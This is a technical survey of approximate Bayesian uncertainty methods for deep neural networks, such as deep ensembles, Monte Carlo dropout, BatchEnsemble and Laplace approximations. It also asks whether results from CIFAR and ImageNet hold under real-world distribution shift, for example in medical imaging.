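# Approximate Bayesian uncertainty for deep neural networks, and whether results on standard image benchmarks hold on real-world tasks

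## Weight posteriors, model averaging and two kinds of uncertainty

Approximate Bayesian methods for deep neural networks estimate how far a network's predictions deserve trust. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training changes these weights until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. An image classifier gives each class a probability, and users commonly read the largest one as the network's confidence. Bayesian methods replace the single trained network with many networks that are all plausible given the training data, and average their probabilities. Researchers have developed and compared these methods mostly on CIFAR and ImageNet, two collections of everyday photographs. How well the findings carry over to medical scans, satellite pictures or wildlife camera images is a separate question.

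The problem appears when a classifier is given an image unlike those it was trained on. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* (2021), Young, Fernandez and colleagues trained networks that matched dermatologists, on the usual measures, at distinguishing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. They then gave one of these networks images of actinic keratosis and seborrheic keratosis, two skin conditions absent from its training set. Its confidence should have been low, but its confidence that these were melanomas did not differ significantly from its confidence on real melanomas. This is partly because the two class probabilities must sum to one, so the network cannot output "neither".

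The other part concerns the choice of a single network. Many settings of the weights would have separated the melanomas from the moles in the training set, but those settings may disagree about a keratosis. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, attribute the overconfidence of modern networks mainly to this choice, because keeping only one network discards the information that the others would have given a different answer.

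### From prior and likelihood to the model average

Let $w$ stand for all the weights of a network and $D$ for a training set of $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The likelihood is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the labels in the training set, so it is high for weights that fit the data. The prior $p(w)$ is a probability distribution over the weights that the modeller fixes before looking at the data, usually a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero, under which very large weights are improbable. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over the weights given the data and the prior:

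$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\; p(w)}{\int \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x_i, w')\; p(w')\, dw'}$$

The numerator multiplies likelihood by prior. The denominator is a single number, the same for every $w$, which makes the probabilities sum to one. To predict the label $y$ of a new image $x$, the Bayesian model average takes the prediction of every possible network and weights it by that network's posterior probability:

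$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\; p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Suppose there are only two candidate networks, A and B, with equal prior probability, and A assigns the training labels twice the probability that B does. The posterior is then 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If A predicts a 0.95 probability of melanoma for a new image and B predicts 0.20, the model average is 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.70. Using only A, the better-fitting network, would give 0.95.

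With real networks the candidates form a continuum, and both integrals run over as many dimensions as there are weights. The network's output depends on its weights in too tangled a way for an exact formula, and brute force is hopeless. A grid with just ten values per weight would have $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ points for a network of a million weights, and each point would require a pass through the whole training set. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, accordingly describe two ways out: sampling from the true posterior, which is exact in the limit but usually too expensive, or replacing the posterior with something simpler. In either case the integral gives way to an ordinary average over a modest number $J$ of networks:

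$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} p(y \mid x, w_j)$$

Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and variational inference differ chiefly in where the weights $w_j$ come from.

### Ordinary training as one point of the posterior

Standard training already has a place in this scheme. Taking the negative logarithm of the posterior turns its product into a sum:

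$$-\log p(w \mid D) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) \;-\; \log p(w) \;+\; \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy loss, which is normally minimised when training a classifier. If each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\alpha$, the second term equals $\lVert w \rVert^2 / 2\alpha^2$ plus a constant, where $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. This is the weight decay penalty, which practitioners add to the loss to keep the weights small. A narrower prior gives a stronger penalty. Minimising the usual loss with weight decay therefore means searching for the weights at which the posterior is highest. The result is called the maximum a posteriori network, or MAP network.

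Treating the trained weights as the peak of the posterior is slightly idealised, since training rarely reaches an exact peak and a deep network's posterior has many. Each region of weight space around a good solution counts as a mode, and the mode a training run ends in depends on its random start. Still, ordinary prediction uses only one setting of the weights and ignores the others that the posterior supports. Wilson and Izmailov describe this as computing the model average with the whole posterior concentrated at one point.

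Whether model averaging makes a difference depends on the shape of the posterior. If nearly all the probability sat in a small region where every network gave the same predictions, the MAP network and the model average would agree, and the extra computation would be wasted. Wilson and Izmailov argue that modern networks instead have so many weights that the data leave them underdetermined, and quite different functions fit the training images about equally well. These functions tend to differ more on inputs farther from the training data, where a warning that the prediction may be wrong is most useful.

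### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

An averaged prediction of 0.5 can mean that every network puts the probability at 0.5, or that half are sure of one class and half of the other. The usual terms for separating these cases are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, define aleatoric uncertainty as the part that comes from noise in the process producing the data, and epistemic uncertainty as the part that comes from ignorance of the true model. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether a lesion is a melanoma, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and no number of further blurred photographs would remove it. If a network is uncertain about a keratosis because it was not trained on any keratoses, the uncertainty is epistemic, and labelled examples should reduce it. A team choosing images for an expert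 to label would therefore waste money on the hopelessly blurred ones.

The usual way to put numbers on the two parts is through entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities $p_c$ over the classes $c$,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has probability one and reaches its maximum when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two classes is $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats. The entropy of the model average then splits exactly into two terms:

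$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y \mid x, D)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\, H\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the entropy of each network's prediction, averaged over networks from the posterior. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the label and the weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the amount by which uncertainty about the label would fall if one learned the true weights. In practice, people compute the epistemic term by subtracting the average of the individual entropies from the entropy of the averaged prediction.

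If two equally weighted networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to a class, their average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. Each network has entropy 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, which is the aleatoric term, and the remaining 0.368 is epistemic. If both networks assign 0.5, the total is still 0.693, but the epistemic term is zero. The table gives two more cases.

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
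|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

With predictions of 0.6 and 0.4, the two networks favour different classes, yet the epistemic term is close to zero because both probabilities are near 0.5. Gillis and Trappenberg report that mutual information has been criticised for this, and describe alternatives that compare the networks' predictions pair by pair. Mutual information is still the standard choice. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) uses it, with five networks, to pick out scans that a doctor should review. The paper treats it as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and does not claim to separate the two kinds fully.

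That caution is justified because the split depends partly on the modeller's choices. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and input features and epistemic under another. For example, a blurred lesion is irreducibly ambiguous to a network given only the photograph, but adding the patient's history as an input may reduce the ambiguity.

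Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty can depend on where the data come from. A much-cited definition describes epistemic uncertainty as what can be "explained away given enough data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Robin Young, 2026) proves that this definition and the mutual-information measure can contradict each other. In the proof, inputs come from two groups, but all the training data come from the first, where labels are coin flips. In the second group, every label equals the same hidden value, which is 0 or 1 with even odds. Data from the first group carry no information about that value. Uncertainty about a label in the second group is therefore $\log 2$, all of it mutual information, and no amount of data from the first group lowers it, though one labelled example from the second group removes it entirely. Similarly, if a hospital adopts a classifier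 built elsewhere, more images from the original site may not reduce uncertainty about the hospital's own patients, while a few local images might reduce it greatly.

### Errors that all the networks share

The last row of the table raises a more basic objection, because two networks that both give 0.9 to the wrong class have an epistemic uncertainty of zero. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) call current methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete" and explain why. The expected error of a learned model has three parts: noise in the data, variance (how much the model would change with another training run or another sample of data) and bias (how far the average of all such models lies from the truth). Disagreement among networks can reflect only variance, so it cannot reveal bias that they all share.

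Their example is a deep ensemble, several networks that differ only in their random starting weights, fitted to points along a curve. On the left, the curve oscillates fast and the data contain almost no noise. The networks all miss the oscillation in the same way, so their predictions differ little where they are wrong, and the method counts the error as noise. It therefore overestimates aleatoric uncertainty and underestimates epistemic uncertainty. The networks also share one training set, so their spread omits the variation that would come from training on different samples.

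The same effect occurs with rare classes in classification. *Not All Confusion Is Equal* (2026), a study of aircraft type recognition, points out that a class can have so few training examples that every sampled network ranks it below competing classes by a similar margin. The networks then agree, so mutual information is near zero where data are scarcest. Objects from outside the training data that resemble familiar ones are another likely source of shared error. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a radiology model that identified a synthetic X-ray of an apple as a breast implant with high confidence. That was a single model, but there is little reason to expect other networks trained on the same images to differ when the resemblance is strong.

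Despite this objection, strong disagreement is still a reason to doubt a prediction, but agreement is only weak evidence that the prediction is right. Jiménez and colleagues similarly advise users in safety-critical settings to treat an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound and to check for bias separately, using held-out data or expert knowledge.

### The standard image sets and distribution shift

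Most comparisons of these methods use a few public datasets. One of these, CIFAR-10, contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes, with 6,000 images per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing.

ImageNet is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that produced the version in common use. That version has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each showed the intended object. Each image has one label.

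Both sets provide in-domain tests, meaning that the test images come from the same source as the training images. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The images may look different, the classes may occur in different proportions, or the labelers may follow different conventions. To imitate a shift in how images look, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 artificial corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and frost, and digital distortions such as heavy compression. They also released CIFAR-10-C, and intended the corrupted images only for testing.

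When a benchmark image is artificially corrupted, its correct label and the type of corruption are known. Real-world shifts are less controlled. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two chest X-ray classifiers on one public collection and tested them on another from a different hospital system, where both the images and the labelling could differ. When the classifiers were wrong, their average confidence was between 0.70 and 0.83, depending on the network and the disease. The questions were yes-or-no, so a confidence of 0.5 would mean no preference for either answer.

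## Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

The most direct way to get several plausible networks is to train the same network several times and keep every result. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) tested this long-established way of raising accuracy as a way to estimate uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, needs only one trained network and varies its predictions by switching off random parts of that network at prediction time.

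### Training and averaging a deep ensemble

The procedure for a classifier has four steps:

1. Choose one architecture and a loss under which honest probabilities score best on average. The cross-entropy loss has this property.
2. Give each of $M$ networks its own random starting weights.
3. Train each network separately on the whole training set, shuffling the examples into a different order each time.
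4. Run a new image through all $M$ networks and average their probabilities, counting each network equally.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried adding training images altered slightly to raise the loss. This helped on some datasets, and they treat it as optional.

Older ensemble methods often train each member on a bootstrap sample, $N$ random draws with replacement from the $N$ training examples. A given example is left out with probability $(1 - 1/N)^N$, or about 0.37 for large $N$, so each member trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bootstrapping made the results worse in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' experiments. Random initialization and shuffling already made the networks differ, and deep networks usually perform better with more data.

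Most deep ensembles have five to ten networks, and five is the default. On ImageNet, a single network misclassified 22.2% of the images, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten misclassified 18.7%. The ensemble of five therefore achieved almost 90% of the error reduction that the ensemble of ten did.

If the target is a number instead of a class, each network outputs a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, and training maximises the probability of the observed values under that Gaussian. The ensemble's prediction is then a mixture of $M$ Gaussians. For convenience, users replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance:

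$$\mu_*(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mu_m(x), \qquad \sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(\mu_m(x) - \mu_*(x)\big)^2$$

The first term of the variance is the average noise variance that the networks predict, and the second is the variance of their means. People usually read the first as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic uncertainty. If two networks predict 10 and 14, each with variance 1, the combined mean is 12 and the combined variance is 1 + 4 = 5.

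### Why independent networks reach different modes

Gradient descent only moves the weights downhill on the loss from their random starting values, so the mode that a training run reaches depends on those values. Shuffling the training data also changes the path. In experiments with language models, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that varying either the starting weights or the data order alone gives most of the benefit of an ensemble.

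An ensemble gains only if its members compute different functions, and networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but not the function. Wilson and Izmailov argue that networks from the same mode tend to make similar predictions, while networks from different modes disagree more, so a second network from the same mode adds little to the average.

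They checked this on a small regression problem for which they could compute the Bayesian model average almost exactly, using 200 runs of a slow sampling method. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to that average. A variational approximation confined to one mode was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data. Drawing more networks from it barely helped, whereas the ensemble improved quickly as it grew. Based on the same reasoning, they proposed MultiSWAG, which also samples networks around each member of an ensemble.

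### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described their method as non-Bayesian. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one setting of the weights is correct and averages only because of uncertainty about which one, so the average narrows to a single model with enough data. An ensemble instead combines models into a more powerful predictor, which can help when no single model is correct.

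Wilson and Izmailov reply that this contrast does not fit deep ensembles. Every member is a MAP network with the same architecture, so the ensemble also narrows as the data increasingly favour one explanation. They add that the aim is to approximate the model average accurately, and that a few well-spread networks can do this better than many faithful samples from one mode.

The recipe omits one part of Bayes' theorem because it doesn't weight each network by its posterior probability. In the earlier melanoma example, the exact average for networks A and B was 0.70, but an ensemble that counted them equally would give 0.575. In a real ensemble, how often a mode appears depends on the random starts and the optimiser, and need not match the mode's share of the posterior.

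Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, looked for differences in behaviour between deep ensembles and exact Bayesian inference. They give an example in which models sampled under exact inference disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even when the individual models are equally unsure about both. They tested ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Disagreement rose on shifted images, but only because each network on its own was less sure about them. Among images with the same average single-network uncertainty, disagreement was nearly identical on familiar and shifted data. They conclude that the ensemble members are not true posterior samples and that the approximation is biased, but take no position on whether to call it Bayesian.

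In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates give a frequentist interpretation of epistemic uncertainty that uses no prior or posterior. They imagine retraining a network on many randomly reweighted copies of the training set, with several random seeds for each copy. They prove that, under standard conditions, the mutual information computed from reweighted copies approaches the Bayesian value as the data grow. The mutual information also splits exactly into a part due to the reweighting and a part due to the seeds. A deep ensemble estimates the seed part, which was larger in their experiments.

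This would explain why ensembles work even though they omit the variation between possible training sets, which Jiménez and colleagues criticised. However, the proof assumes that some setting of the weights is exactly right and that the data can identify it. Deep networks break the second condition because swapping hidden units changes the weights but not the function. The experiments therefore support the frequentist reading better than the theorem does.

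### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. For each training example, it sets the output of each hidden unit to zero with a fixed probability, the dropout rate. The random pattern of zeros is a mask. In ordinary use the masks disappear after training, and the full network makes a single prediction with suitably scaled weights. Monte Carlo dropout keeps them:

1. Train one network with dropout and weight decay.
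2. Leave dropout switched on, and pass the new image through the network $T$ times with a fresh random mask each time.
3. Average the $T$ sets of probabilities, and use their spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Monte Carlo dropout requires no retraining if the network was already trained with dropout. For regression, Gal and Ghahramani add a constant noise term to the variance of the $T$ outputs.

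Their argument that this is Bayesian starts from the observation that dropping a unit has the same effect as setting the weights leaving it to zero. If $W$ is the weight matrix of a layer and $z$ is a random list of ones and zeros, each pass uses the matrix $W \cdot \mathrm{diag}(z)$. The masks therefore define a probability distribution $q(w)$ over networks. Variational inference chooses, from a family of such distributions, the one closest to the posterior, by minimising

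$$-\int q(w)\,\log p(D \mid w)\,dw \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

where $p(D \mid w)$ is the likelihood and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ lies from the prior. Drawing one random mask per example gives an unbiased estimate of the first term, and this estimate is the loss that dropout training already computes. For a Gaussian prior, the second term reduces approximately to weight decay. Ordinary dropout training thus minimises the variational objective, up to scaling. Strictly, the posterior in their derivation belongs to a deep Gaussian process, a related model that places probabilities directly on functions.

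"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) describes a network trained on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements and used to predict a value far outside the range of the data. Ordinary dropout gave an absurd value with no indication of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout also gave an absurd value, but its predictions were more spread out than they were within the range of the data.

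### The dropout rate and the amount of data

The main objection to Monte Carlo dropout is that the user's choice of dropout rate largely fixes the spread of the predictions. Suppose a model has a single weight $m$ and must predict one number from noisy observations that average 2. Each pass outputs $m$, or zero if the weight is dropped. Least-squares training with dropout sets $m = 2$, and at a dropout rate of 0.1 the outputs have a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.6$, whatever the number of observations. If the noise has standard deviation 1 and the prior is very wide, the posterior's standard deviation would be 0.1 with 100 observations and 0.01 with 10,000.

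Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this result for any network. Adding exact copies of the training data leaves the average loss unchanged, so training with the same dropout rate and penalty gives the same network and the same spread. A posterior would narrow if those copies were new observations. They concede that the example is somewhat contrived, but Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, also found in experiments that the estimate of epistemic uncertainty did not respond to the amount of training data. The estimate grew with the size of the network's output, as it would in the one-weight model if the observations averaged 4 instead of 2.

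Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) had already acknowledged the problem with a fixed dropout rate in *Concrete Dropout*. With the rate fixed, a network can reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, which eventually worsens the fit. They therefore learn the rate along with the weights, replacing the on-off mask with a smooth approximation so that gradient descent can adjust the rate. They also add a loss term that pushes the rate towards 0.5 but has less influence as the dataset grows. On artificial regression data, the learned rates fell from about 0.5 with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. Osband and colleagues note that the method does not guarantee how fast this happens or how close the result comes to exact inference.

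The masks also restrict which networks can enter the average. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) fitted a model with ten weights. The masks allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ versions of it, none of which was the true model, so the approximation gave the true model zero probability. This alone is weak evidence, because a handful of independently trained networks would also miss the exact true model. Their more serious point is that all 1,024 versions are made by zeroing some of the same trained weights. The versions therefore follow this pattern whether or not the posterior has a similar shape.

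Whether this matters in practice depends on whether the spread still grows where the data are thin. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) fitted small networks to points along a curve with a gap in the middle. Two reference methods, a Gaussian process and a sampled Bayesian network, gave wider intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but Monte Carlo dropout gave nearly the same width everywhere. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts widened the intervals in those regions, but this requires training an ensemble. The result conflicts with the carbon dioxide demonstration, and both come from small regression problems. Users therefore have to check whether the spread grows on unfamiliar inputs.

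### Cost and BatchEnsemble

The main advantage of Monte Carlo dropout over deep ensembles is that it requires less training and storage. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) explains, for industrial image classification, that an ensemble's computing and memory requirements grow in proportion to its size, because each member needs its own training run, copy of the weights and pass at prediction time. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run and one copy of the weights, though finding a good dropout rate can take more runs. It still needs $T$ passes per image. Running them in parallel, given enough hardware, shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

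BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, tries to get the variety of an ensemble at close to the memory cost of one network. All members share a weight matrix $W$ in each layer. Member $k$ also has two short lists of numbers, $r_k$ and $s_k$, and its own weights are

$$W_k = W \circ r_k s_k^{\top}$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. The lists rescale the rows and columns of the shared matrix. Training adjusts $W$ and all the lists together. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights, while a four-member BatchEnsemble needs 262,144 + 4 × 1,024 = 266,240. A graphics processor can compute all the members' predictions in one batch.

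| Method | Training runs | Stored weights | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 copy | 1 pass |
| Deep ensemble of $M$ | $M$ | $M$ copies | $M$ passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1, plus any tuning of the rate | 1 copy | $T$ passes |
| BatchEnsemble of $K$ | 1 | 1 copy plus short lists | 1 batch, with about $K$ times the arithmetic |

Two evaluations from 2026 disagree about how well BatchEnsemble works. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) compared it with the other methods on CIFAR-10, using the same architecture throughout. The table gives the results. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The epistemic columns give the disagreement between members on clean images and on heavily corrupted ones.

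| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Epistemic, clean | Epistemic, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

BatchEnsemble scored about the same as a single network, and its members hardly disagreed even on corrupted images. In a test on handwritten digits, four members had almost identical weights and almost never predicted different classes. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute Wen and colleagues' better results largely to wider, deeper networks and longer training, and leave open whether the members would differ more at that scale.

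In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) used tabular and time-series data instead of images, and found that BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles and clearly beat Monte Carlo dropout. In one regression test, they reserved examples with extreme values of two important features for testing, so the test set contained values beyond the training range. BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble had similar prediction errors, about a third of those of Monte Carlo dropout and the single network. The epistemic part of the variance rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble, which means its members did come to disagree, and from 0.001 to 0.386 for the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble may therefore suit some data better than others. Measuring how often its members disagree takes little compute and shows whether it is acting as an ensemble.

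### Ensembles and larger single networks

An ensemble of five has five times as many weights as one member, which raises the question of whether one larger network would do as well. Averaging improves a prediction by an amount that depends on how much the members differ. This is easy to see with the Brier score, the sum over classes of the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better:

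$$\text{ensemble's score} = \text{average score of the members} - \text{variance of their predictions}$$

Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.1. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82. Averaging their predictions instead gives a probability of 0.5, which scores 0.50. The difference of 0.32 is the variance of the networks' predictions, summed over both classes.

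Abe and colleagues tested whether this gain is special to ensembles. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, a standard image network, with a single wider network that had the same Brier score on CIFAR-10, 0.084. For each test image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on one ResNet-18. The correlation between these improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newly collected test set, about as high as between two ensembles of equal performance. The wider network helped on largely the same images as the ensemble.

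Abe and colleagues also compared ensembles with large collections of single networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Among single networks, performance on the original test set closely predicts performance on shifted images. Ensembles followed the same trend, so they did better on shifted images only by as much as their better performance on the original test set would predict. The comparisons matched models by performance, not computation, so they do not show which option needs less computation. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a simple and dependable improvement, because finding and training a single network that matches an ensemble is not always easy.

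Later work compares ensembles with single networks of the same total size. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) studies random-feature models, which are simplified networks in which only the last layer learns. The variance of such a model is roughly inversely proportional to its number of features, so an ensemble of small models varies about as much as one large model with the same total number of features. Deep ensembles and larger single networks also performed about equally well in the paper's experiments. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves that, for regression with similar models, one large model has the lowest error for a given total size if the penalty on its weights is well tuned.

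*Pre-training under infinite compute* studies language models when text is limited but computing power is not. Once models were large enough, two with 300 million weights each did better together than one with 600 million. Three models together reached a lower loss than the researchers extrapolated for a single model of unlimited size. Large ensembles worked best when their members were trained with more passes through the data and less weight decay than a single model needs, so comparisons that reuse a single model's settings may understate what an ensemble can do.

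*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that, at equal budgets, most ensembles still have a higher loss than the larger single model. The gap narrows as models grow, and the fitted trends predict that ensembles will eventually have the lower loss. Whether ensembles do better thus seems to depend on model size and on whether data or computing power is scarcer. Medical image collections are often small, which might favour ensembles, but neither study tested image classifiers.

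## Gaussian approximations around a trained network: Laplace and SWAG

The Laplace approximation and SWAG start from one trained network and place a Gaussian distribution around its weights. The Gaussian should be wider in directions where changing the weights does less harm to the fit to the training data. The Laplace approximation computes these widths from the curvature of the loss at the trained weights. SWAG estimates them from the weights that stochastic gradient descent passes through late in training.

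### Deriving the Laplace approximation

Let $L(w)$ be the cross-entropy loss summed over the training set plus the weight decay penalty. As shown earlier, this equals $-\log p(w \mid D)$ up to a constant. At the MAP network $w^*$ the loss is at a minimum, so its slope is zero, and the first term that matters in a Taylor expansion is the quadratic one:

$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^{\top} H\, (w - w^*)$$

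Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $w^*$. Taking the exponential of $-L$ recovers the posterior, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian:

$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(w;\; w^*,\; H^{-1}\big)$$

The mean is the trained network and the covariance is the inverse of the curvature. Where the loss rises steeply, the variance is small.

For example, in the one-weight model used earlier to criticise Monte Carlo dropout, with $N$ observations, noise of standard deviation 1 and a very wide prior, the loss is $\sum_i (y_i - m)^2/2$. Its second derivative is $N$, so the approximation's standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{N}$. This is the correct posterior value and, unlike the spread from dropout, it shrinks as the data grow.

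The method gives an exact answer here because the loss is quadratic. For neural networks, whose loss is not quadratic, *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) describes it as a pragmatic local estimate around one trained solution.

Laplace approximations date from the eighteenth century, and David MacKay applied them to small neural networks in 1992. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) argued that deep learning researchers had neglected them because they wrongly thought them computationally demanding, hard to implement and inaccurate. The method needs no change to training, so it also works on a network that someone else trained. Daxberger and colleagues released software for PyTorch, and *laplax* (2025) provides similar software for JAX.

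### Making the curvature affordable

If each weight has a Gaussian prior with precision $\lambda$ (variance $1/\lambda$), the Hessian is $\lambda I$ plus the curvature from the training data. For a network with a million weights, this matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights.

The exact Hessian may also fail to define a Gaussian, because that requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) measured the curvature of a network fully trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. The curvature ranged from −272 to 3,580 across directions, and a negative curvature would imply a negative variance.

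The standard remedy is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, or GGN:

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i^{\top} \Lambda_i\, J_i$$

The Jacobian $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs for image $i$ with respect to every weight, and $\Lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The GGN leaves out the network's second derivatives, so its curvature is never negative. In a two-class problem $\Lambda_i$ is $p_i(1 - p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 when $p_i$ is 0.5 but about 0.01 when $p_i$ is 0.99. When a network fits its training images with near certainty, the prior therefore determines much of the Gaussian's width.

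For common losses, the GGN equals the Fisher information matrix, which averages over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The empirical Fisher uses the actual training labels instead. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) warns that this substitution can severely distort the curvature. But Daxberger and colleagues found the empirical Fisher better at detecting out-of-distribution images, while the GGN tended to do better on in-domain measures.

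The GGN is as large as the Hessian, so users simplify it further. There are three common ways to do this:

- **Diagonal:** keep one curvature value per weight and ignore how weights vary together.
- **Kronecker-factored (KFAC):** ignore correlations between layers, and approximate each layer's block as $A \otimes B$. The matrix $A$ describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and $B$ describes the gradients at its outputs. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other.
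- **Last layer only:** treat the final layer's weights as uncertain and keep all the others fixed at their trained values.

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its full block has about 69 billion entries. KFAC needs two 512 by 512 matrices, with 524,288 entries in total. A last layer with 512 inputs and ten classes has 5,120 weights, so its full matrix has about 26 million entries.

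Daxberger and colleagues compared the diagonal and KFAC approximations with the full matrix on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. KFAC gave about the same test likelihood as the full matrix and took half as long to make predictions, 31 seconds against 63. The full matrix was better at detecting images from other datasets, scoring 0.876 against KFAC's 0.836, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The diagonal approximation scored 0.832 and had the worst likelihood of the three.

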